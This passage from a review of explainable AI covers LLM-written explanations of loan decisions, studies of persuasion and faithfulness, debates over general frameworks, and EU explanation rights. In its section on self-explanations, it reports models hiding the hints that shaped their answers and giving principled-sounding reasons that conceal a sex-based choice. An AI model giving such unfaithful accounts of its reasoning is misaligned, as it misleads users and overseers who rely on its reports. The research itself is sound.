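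The refused loan applicant is in a different position because the bank has already made its decision. She still has choices, such as whether to challenge the refusal, and an evaluative system could show her the evidence for and against each option. But the bank would be supplying the system, and some of that evidence might count against the bank.

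## Can language models that answer questions serve as a general explainer?

Most of the systems in these experiments gave everyone in a group the same kind of explanation. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can respond to whatever a person asks. The refused loan applicant might write, "My neighbour got a loan, so why didn't I?" This question didn't fit Matarese and colleagues' interpreter module, which needed a foil that hadn't happened. A language model can recognise the comparison with the neighbour, and if the applicant's question is vague, it can ask what she expected. It can leave out technical terms for her and use them with a loan officer. It can also refer back to what it already told her, like the program in Miller's imaginary conversation about the spider.

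Explanation between people is contrastive and social, and a language model seems able to handle both without a separate design for each audience. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used GPT-4 to build an explainer for loan decisions. It reads a question, runs one of five explanation tools and puts the result into words. The tools include SHAP, a counterfactual method and one that reruns the loan model with changed details. When a user asks what would happen if the applicant had less debt, the program can therefore get the answer from the loan model, a check that Matarese and colleagues' architecture lacked.

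A language model can put another system's explanation into words, or it can explain its own output, as when a chatbot recommends a mortgage and gives its reasons. A bank can compare a language model's explanation of its loan model with the results from the explanation tools, but there are no such results to compare with a chatbot's reasons for its own advice.

A language model can give reasons for another system's decision without any information about how that system works. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) tests such reasons for predictions of what shoppers will buy again. The researchers check whether the reasons are relevant to several models, and don't offer them as a replacement for methods that explain a particular model. If a bank gave a chatbot only the woman's application and asked why the bank's software had refused her, the chatbot's answer would be a guess.

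### From scores to a letter

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a common procedure for turning attribution scores into prose:

1. A predictive model estimates the applicant's risk and refuses her if it is above a threshold.
2. SHAP scores each feature, and the three with the largest effects go forward.
3. A program writes instructions for the language model. They include the three scores, the applicant's details, the typical values for accepted applicants and a description of what SHAP values mean.
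4. The language model writes an explanation of up to 250 words.

One of the resulting letters, based on German loan data from the 1970s, gives the length of the loan as the main reason for a refusal. The applicant had asked for 48 months, while accepted applicants averaged around 18.

Errors can enter throughout this process, and comparing the letter with the SHAP scores reveals only some of them.

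| Where the error enters | What can go wrong | Would the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model misjudges the applicant | No |
| Attribution | The scores misrepresent how the model works | No |
| Selection | The top three features leave out one she could easily change | No |
| Wording | The letter gives a wrong value, direction or order of importance | Yes |
| Story | The language model invents a reason why a feature matters | No |

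Van den Bulck and her colleagues had five language models describe 400 cases in which a predictive model had, for example, classed someone as a bad credit risk or predicted that they would fail the bar exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a feature had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and only 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. In 86% of these errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them.

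Such errors are hard to spot because they sound reasonable. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed the letter might open an account and make the model less likely to accept her.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had experience in that range, the explanations gave the correct direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

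Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such differences in accuracy between groups. But when the instructions included race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often assured non-white law school applicants that their race had played no role. These assurances took up space in the applicants' letters, which mentioned an average of 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the instructions left race out. This is awkward for a general explainer, which needs information about people to adapt its explanations to them.

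Engineers can automate the check on wording. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the facts from an explanation, so that a program can compare them with the SHAP scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a step that sends corrections back. But SHAP scores don't show why a feature matters. GPT-4o mini supplied its own reason when it wrote that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

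Even with a language model, a design team still has to study its users to learn what they need from an explanation. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a software package that adds text from a language model to SHAP's output, tailors the text using feature descriptions and background information that people enter as settings. These settings make an explanation easier to adapt once the team knows its users.

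### More persuasive, but no more accurate

He and colleagues tested their explainer with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, while the others also got explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats or the language model. The table shows how often people accepted good advice that contradicted them, how often they resisted bad advice, and how accurate their final decisions were.

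| Source of explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model | 48% | 11% | 63% |

The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who used the language model resisted bad advice significantly less often than those who used the dashboard. They were also significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the loan model, although they took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues suspect that interactive explanations make people think they understand the system better than they do. Each person saw only about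 three wrong recommendations, so the rates for individuals are rough.

The chat about the user's own reasons drew on Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. It encouraged people to examine the features behind their first decision, but it did no better than the ordinary chat. The AI still recommended a decision, so this only partly tested his idea.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, these readers estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP scores and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. When the researchers corrupted the inputs, the explanations seemed to make readers less likely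 to flag unreliable forecasts. Because the readers were language models, the experiment is weaker evidence about people than He and colleagues' study.

### A model's reasons for its own answers

When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can be plausible (convincing to the reader) without being faithful (accurate about how the model produced the answer). Language models learn from human writing, including the reasons people give for things, so they can produce a convincing reason for almost any answer.

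Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers can put a hint in a question and see whether the model uses it without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint, even though it had influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews mixed findings. One study found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but another found that unfaithful reasoning was also common without planted hints.

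Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes:

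(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The victims' sex seems to have affected the choice, but the stated principle doesn't mention it.

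Mayne and colleagues also replaced the explanations with ones written by other developers' models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, these removed 31.7% of the errors, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations had an advantage in every family tested, which suggests that models have some access to how they reach their answers. But the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit without that access. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, as with a simple model that imitates the bank's network.

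The larger commercial models' explanations of themselves weren't clearly more faithful than those of the smaller ones, so the problem may not disappear as models become more capable. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, suggests using such tests in training. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

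### Explanations or probabilities?

A simpler way to help people judge an answer is to show the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with written explanations.

First, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing a text or heat map explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but it rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

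In the next experiment, 100 other students each solved ten puzzles in one of five conditions, with 20 students per condition. In four of the conditions, they had help from an AI that got six of the puzzles right. Students who saw written explanations solved 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong (about 13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw probabilities. But the differences in this rate across the four conditions with AI help fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly across these conditions either.

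Even if the difference is real, the explanations may not have caused it. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each condition. The students saw a probability for each of the eight possible answers instead of a single confidence figure, which could have helped them find a better answer as well as doubt the AI's first choice.

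The results were very different for 80 students who answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who read explanations by ChatGPT-5 recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. The group that read explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, significantly more than any other group and more than the AI's 60%. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying error, but further tests support the accuracy result.

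Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may suit verbal problems better than visual ones. The instructions to the AI may also have mattered. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, while for the puzzles they asked Claude to explain only the best one. The LSAT explanations may therefore have worked more like Miller's proposal to let people compare the evidence for different options.

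The first version of the paper, from April 2026, drew a stronger conclusion. Cohen and colleagues argued in its abstract that designers should prioritise appropriate reliance and error recovery over persuasive fluency. Its title was "The Persuasion Paradox", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). Cohen and colleagues changed the title in the August revision, where they reported that the differences in recovery were not significant and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere. The latest version keeps that conclusion.

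Other research suggests that written explanations can persuade people without making them more accurate. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve their accuracy. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by language models changed how plausible people found the answers, even though people could have relied on everyday knowledge.

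### Reasons that people recognise

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) starts from how users think about a decision. The researchers interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud while judging whether product reviews were real or fake. Participants tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. Contradictions and sales talk made them suspicious.

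The researchers wrote these cues into instructions telling ChatGPT 5.0 to classify a review, name the cues it found and describe how a reader would interpret them. In a second set of instructions, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. In one explanation, ChatGPT called a review fake partly because the reviewer had bought the product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and also as a birthday gift for a son.

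The researchers then showed 166 people these written explanations alongside those from another method, which highlighted important words in the review. Participants compared the two for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The written explanations averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for requiring less effort. Several of the ratings were almost perfectly correlated, so they may reflect one strong overall preference.

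The comparison doesn't show how much the interviews contributed, because it didn't include explanations that ChatGPT wrote without the cues. ChatGPT had also classified all the reviews correctly, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

Naveed and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations were faithful. They designed the instructions to reflect how users reason, not how the classifier works. A reader can check whether the review contradicts itself, but can't tell whether the contradiction led ChatGPT to call it fake. The researchers could have tested this by removing the contradiction and seeing whether the classification changed.

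Users' ideas can also be wrong. One interviewee believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then learned that this wasn't always true. An explanation built on such a belief could reinforce it, a danger Herman described in 2017. Naveed and colleagues recognise the conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility. They propose judging an explanation both by how well it represents the system's decision and by how well it connects that decision to evidence people can assess.

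### What language models make easier

Language models make the conversational part of the general problem much easier. One program can take questions in ordinary words, choose among explanation methods and phrase the result for different audiences. Earlier designers had to build these abilities separately or leave them to future work. But a fluent reply doesn't prove the model has identified the right foil. To test that, researchers would have to compare the foil it chose with the alternative the person had in mind.

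Users' information needs remain hard to meet because people can't always ask about what they don't know. An applicant who assumes that paying down her debts will get her a loan may never ask whether it would. The explainer could raise the point itself, but it would need some idea of what she believes. It would also have to help her notice when the bank's model is wrong, and He and colleagues' results suggest that conversation alone can make errors harder to notice.

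The quality of an explanation also depends on the information and tools available to the language model. If the applicant asks how much more she would have to earn, an explainer that can rerun the bank's model can find the answer. An explainer that has only the scores "income −20, debts −10" can't work it out, but it can still write a confident reply.

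## Why is a general framework still missing, and should there be one?

By 2026, researchers had proposed many frameworks that were general in some respect, but the field hadn't settled on any of them. At least five problems could plausibly explain this, though it is easier to show that each one exists than that it has held back a general framework.

### What is holding it back?

Some explanation methods work only with particular types of model, such as those that trace gradients through a neural network. But Martens and colleagues point out that many post-hoc methods work with any predictive model, so dependence on model type can't explain much of the fragmentation. A more serious technical problem is that even when a method works with every model and people agree on what makes an explanation satisfactory, several explanations of the same decision may qualify. With some methods, a minor change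 in the inputs also changes the explanations. A general framework would need a rule for choosing among possible explanations, and the best choice depends on what the explanation is for.

Several papers document the lack of agreed definitions. According to Martens and colleagues, some scholars regard an explanation as the answer to a "why" or "how" question, while others regard it as a hypothesis that links causes to effects. In 2020, Ciatto and colleagues complained about inconsistent terms, and in 2026, Hughes and colleagues still found no set definition of human-centred explainable AI.

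Lawmakers also use different terms for what must be explained. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European think tank on regulation, lists the terms in EU laws and proposals. One text requires "reasons" for a decision, others require the "main parameters", and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Translations of "meaningful" differ too. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the ruling on the Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the Polish one emphasises importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and relied on the purpose of the law to work out what companies must explain. Disagreement about words is therefore an obstacle, but people can sometimes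 work around it.

There is also good evidence that a person's information needs are hard to infer. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, compare the problem to searching hundreds of hours of security footage from a bank's entrance. An investigator may need only three seconds of footage, but which seconds she needs depends on whether she is looking for a robber, an accomplice or a witness. She may not know this until the investigation is under way. Liao and colleagues similarly found that people in their hospital project asked "why" for several different reasons.

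Sovrano and his co-authors go further and call the problem computationally irreducible, a term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out without running them. They support this with the analogy rather than a proof, so the claim that needs can't be predicted remains a conjecture. The difficulty of predicting needs helps explain why nobody has built a system that reliably adapts to each person. It is less of an obstacle to a general definition or to a design procedure in which a team asks people what they need.

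The separation between disciplines is only partly documented. CERRE reported in 2023 that most research on explainable AI had focused on data scientists' needs, while a growing body of work in human-computer interaction studied users. In 2017, Miller and colleagues had found little use of social science, but they reviewed only 17 papers. A more recent clue is that a human-computer interaction expert who re-sorted Hughes and colleagues' design principles sometimes read them differently from the original team. But the fields do cooperate. A legal scholar and a computer scientist wrote the CERRE report, and Sovrano's team also combines computing and law.

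Researchers may gain more from proposing a new framework than from testing an old one, but this is a conjecture. Suffian and colleagues saw a trend towards new methods, and many reviews end with a new proposal, but this shows only what researchers publish, not what journals and employers reward. Researchers could also favour new frameworks because testing takes more work. A team can write a framework without recruiting anyone, but may have to recruit doctors or loan officers to test one. Comparing how often journals accept new frameworks and tests of existing ones would help to separate the two explanations.

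### The case for shared structure

Researchers disagree about whether a general framework is worth pursuing. Supporters argue that without a shared structure, researchers can't build on each other's results. Suppose a study finds that doctors notice more of a system's mistakes when they can see how uncertain it is. A bank can't tell whether this applies to its loan officers unless it knows which features of the doctors' situation mattered and whether its officers share them. A common way of describing users, tasks and explanations would let the bank compare the two situations. Shared measures, which the field mostly lacks, would then let it check whether the result holds for its officers.

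Generalists also want rules to apply evenly. If two lenders refuse similar applicants, both applicants should receive explanations of the same standard, and a regulator supervising both lenders needs a common way to judge those explanations. CERRE recommends that the European Commission harmonise the requirements in different EU laws and suggests that European standards bodies develop a framework for meaningful explanations.

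The main danger of a common standard is that companies could comply with it without helping anyone. CERRE acknowledges that under the GDPR, transparency requirements can become box-ticking that has little to do with how people think. A standard form could make this worse, because a bank could fill it in without finding out whether applicants understand it. Latvian lenders may already be able to meet their formal duty with an answer that tells the applicant little.

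Generalists can reply that this objection applies to standard forms, not to a standard for the result. A regulator could require evidence that most refused applicants can identify which of their data counted against them, and let each bank choose how to achieve this.

### Can one explanation suit everyone?

Sovrano and colleagues argue that a one-size-fits-all explanation can't be user-centred in a complex field. A short explanation will leave out details that some people need, while one that covers everything anyone might need makes each person search through a lot of irrelevant material.

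Suppose there are 100 facts about the bank's decisions that an applicant might want to know, and each applicant needs three of them. A letter with five facts will probably leave out something that many applicants need, while a letter with all 100 will give each applicant the three she needs along with 97 she doesn't.

The strength of this argument depends on how much people's needs overlap. If nearly every refused applicant needs the same three facts, the short letter works well. Sovrano and his co-authors accept that one explanation may be enough in a simple field, but reply that people need explanations most in complex ones. Still, they overstate their case when they say such explanations are not user-centred "by construction". A bank could develop a single letter with a wide range of applicants, test it on them, and revise it until most could use it. That process would be human-centred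 even though everyone received the same letter.

The argument also doesn't rule out a general framework, because the same framework can lead to different explanations for different people. For example, design teams using the question bank of Liao and colleagues all work from the same list of questions but can give different users different answers.

### Needs that come from roles and institutions

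Contextualists think adapting explanations to individuals isn't enough, because what people need to know also depends on their work and on the institutions around them. In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl called for a "sociotechnical" approach, in which researchers study an AI system together with the people and organisations that use it, and keep questioning their own assumptions about users.

Ehsan, Riedl and others later proposed "social transparency", which means showing who else has used a system's recommendations, what they did, when and why. A loan officer might learn that a colleague overruled the bank's model last week because the applicant's employer had just reopened a factory. She couldn't learn this from SHAP, because the information isn't in the model.

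Mingels and Penders provide recent evidence from medicine. They reanalysed Dutch interviews conducted in 2024 for a study of what information people needed about systems that support clinical decisions. Mingels and Penders instead examined how people decide which knowledge is relevant, what a system is worth and who is responsible for using it properly.

They found that clinicians' needs varied with role and setting, and that clinicians tried out AI systems in practice and developed their own informal expertise. Clinicians relied on institutions for trust and accountability, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertain or mistaken outputs. This lack of support matters for explanation research because a doctor who learns from an explanation that the system has made a mistake may still not know whether she is allowed to overrule it or who will support her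 if she does.

Sixteen interviews in one country can't establish how common these problems are. Mingels and Penders also interpreted the interviews using theories that already treat knowledge as a product of social circumstances, so their conclusion is less surprising. Needs that vary can still have something in common. Researchers could check, for example, whether loan officers and teachers share the clinicians' preference for guidance they can act on.

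Martens and colleagues raise a different doubt, that the people involved may have conflicting interests. They list five purposes for explanations, including getting people to accept a system, justifying its decisions and revealing its errors. A manager who wants customers to accept the system might prefer an explanation that doesn't draw attention to its errors. Regulators may need thorough documentation, while users want something simple.

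Two of their examples show how hard these conflicts can be to resolve. In one, a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have received the loan with an income above $3,000. She may find this useful, but Martens and his co-authors list it as a bad explanation because it reveals the bank's confidential threshold. In the other, a bank tells an applicant that she would have needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. It deliberately doesn't tell her that the system would have approved her if she had been a man. The bank would rather withhold information in both examples, but the case for disclosure is much stronger in the second. Researchers can't determine how to weigh a bank's secrets against an applicant's rights by studying what users understand.

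Martens and colleagues conclude that finding a good explanation is an ill-defined problem, probably with many answers that depend on the context. They warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for a decision escape scrutiny. But they also offer something general, a list of seven flaws:

- unfaithful to the model or data;
- irrelevant to the user or context;
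- unstable from one run to the next;
- incoherent or too complex;
- revealing private or confidential information;
- unnecessary for the user's purpose;
- cherry-picked to hide other evidence.

A hospital could check its explanations against this list as easily as a bank could. The doubts therefore count more against a universal method for producing good explanations than against a general account of what can go wrong. But the list doesn't resolve conflicts between the flaws. If a bank leaves its income threshold out of an explanation to protect a secret, the explanation may be irrelevant to the applicant's needs.

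### A common procedure with local content

A middle position is to standardise how teams develop explanations and leave the content to each setting. CERRE proposes a procedure of this kind. It derives five purposes from legal requirements:

- letting people contest a decision;
- reducing imbalances of information;
- controlling how well a system performs;
- evaluating individual decisions;
- making public administration transparent.

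It combines these with four audiences (data scientists, system operators, people affected by the system, and regulators, judges or auditors) and four situations. The situations are design and testing, supervision of a system while it runs, human involvement in each decision, and later challenges or investigations. This gives up to 80 combinations, though many would rarely occur.

The refused applicant is the person affected, and her purpose is to contest the decision after it has been made. A loan officer who must approve each recommendation has a different purpose and situation, so the same procedure would lead to a different explanation. The bank could still use one underlying system for both. Sovrano and colleagues propose separating the production of "explainable information" from the act of explaining. The bank's information might include the applicant's data, records of the model's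 training and the results of rerunning the model. Another part of the system would then select and arrange what each person needs, and only this part would have to be user-centred.

This position answers the one-size-fits-all objection without requiring every bank and hospital to start from nothing. It also fits the evidence on information needs better than a fixed list of contents would. But a procedure can be too general to help much. "Find out what people need and give it to them" applies everywhere but gives little guidance on how to do it. Two banks could also follow the same steps carefully and still give their applicants very different amounts of information, which is the unevenness that generalists want to avoid.

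A useful procedure therefore needs requirements that an explanation can fail. It could require the bank to check every explanation against its model and test whether applicants can use it to challenge a mistake. To judge explanations, Sovrano and his co-authors borrow three measures from an international usability standard: effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. They consider satisfaction one of the most important, but nearly empty explanations can satisfy people, so effectiveness is a better guide for the refused applicant.

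### A right to an explanation in practice

European law is a test of whether a general duty to explain can work, because the GDPR gives people the same right to an explanation whether an automated decision concerns a loan, a job or a phone contract. In the Austrian case, a customer known as CK was refused a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the automated credit check, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

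An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough. The city authority rejected CK's request to enforce the ruling, even though the company had provided nothing further, so she went to court again. An expert appointed by that court recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

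In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can demand a concise and easily understandable explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a company must provide one however complex its system is. The explanation must let the person tell which of their personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

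The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the fictional bank's counterfactual about income probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because the applicant wouldn't learn from it that the bank also used her debts.

Companies can't refuse to explain just because the answer contains trade secrets. If they believe it does, they must give the protected information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. The ruling offers one answer to the conflict that Martens and colleagues describe by having an independent body, instead of the bank, decide each case.

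The ruling fits the middle position well. It sets a general purpose for explanations, which is to help people express their view and contest the decision, but the content depends on the case. By requiring an account of what the company "actually applied", the Court also ruled out plausible explanations that don't match the system. But the judgment doesn't include a method for checking whether an explanation of an opaque model is faithful, or a test of whether ordinary people understand it. The case also supports the contextualists, because a right to an explanation is much less useful without institutions that enforce it promptly. More than five years after CK first won in court, judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

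### A newer right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring. The table compares it with the GDPR right, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with such effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
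| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the AI system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Important limit | An authority or court must weigh claims of trade secrecy | Applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right |

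Article 86 can therefore help a loan applicant when a loan officer made the final decision based on a model's advice, which the GDPR right may not cover. It also requires an explanation of the whole decision, including the AI system's role. This is closer to what contextualists ask for than an explanation of the model alone.

It is less clear when people can use the right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and Article 86 formally applies from that date. But amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems that Article 86 covers. This suggests that an applicant can't effectively rely on Article 86 before then, because the law doesn't yet classify the bank's system as high-risk.

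Some applicants may have to wait longer, because the amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps an old model unchanged could therefore remain exempt from Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

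For now, a refused applicant in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national rules such as Latvia's. The GDPR may change, since a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).
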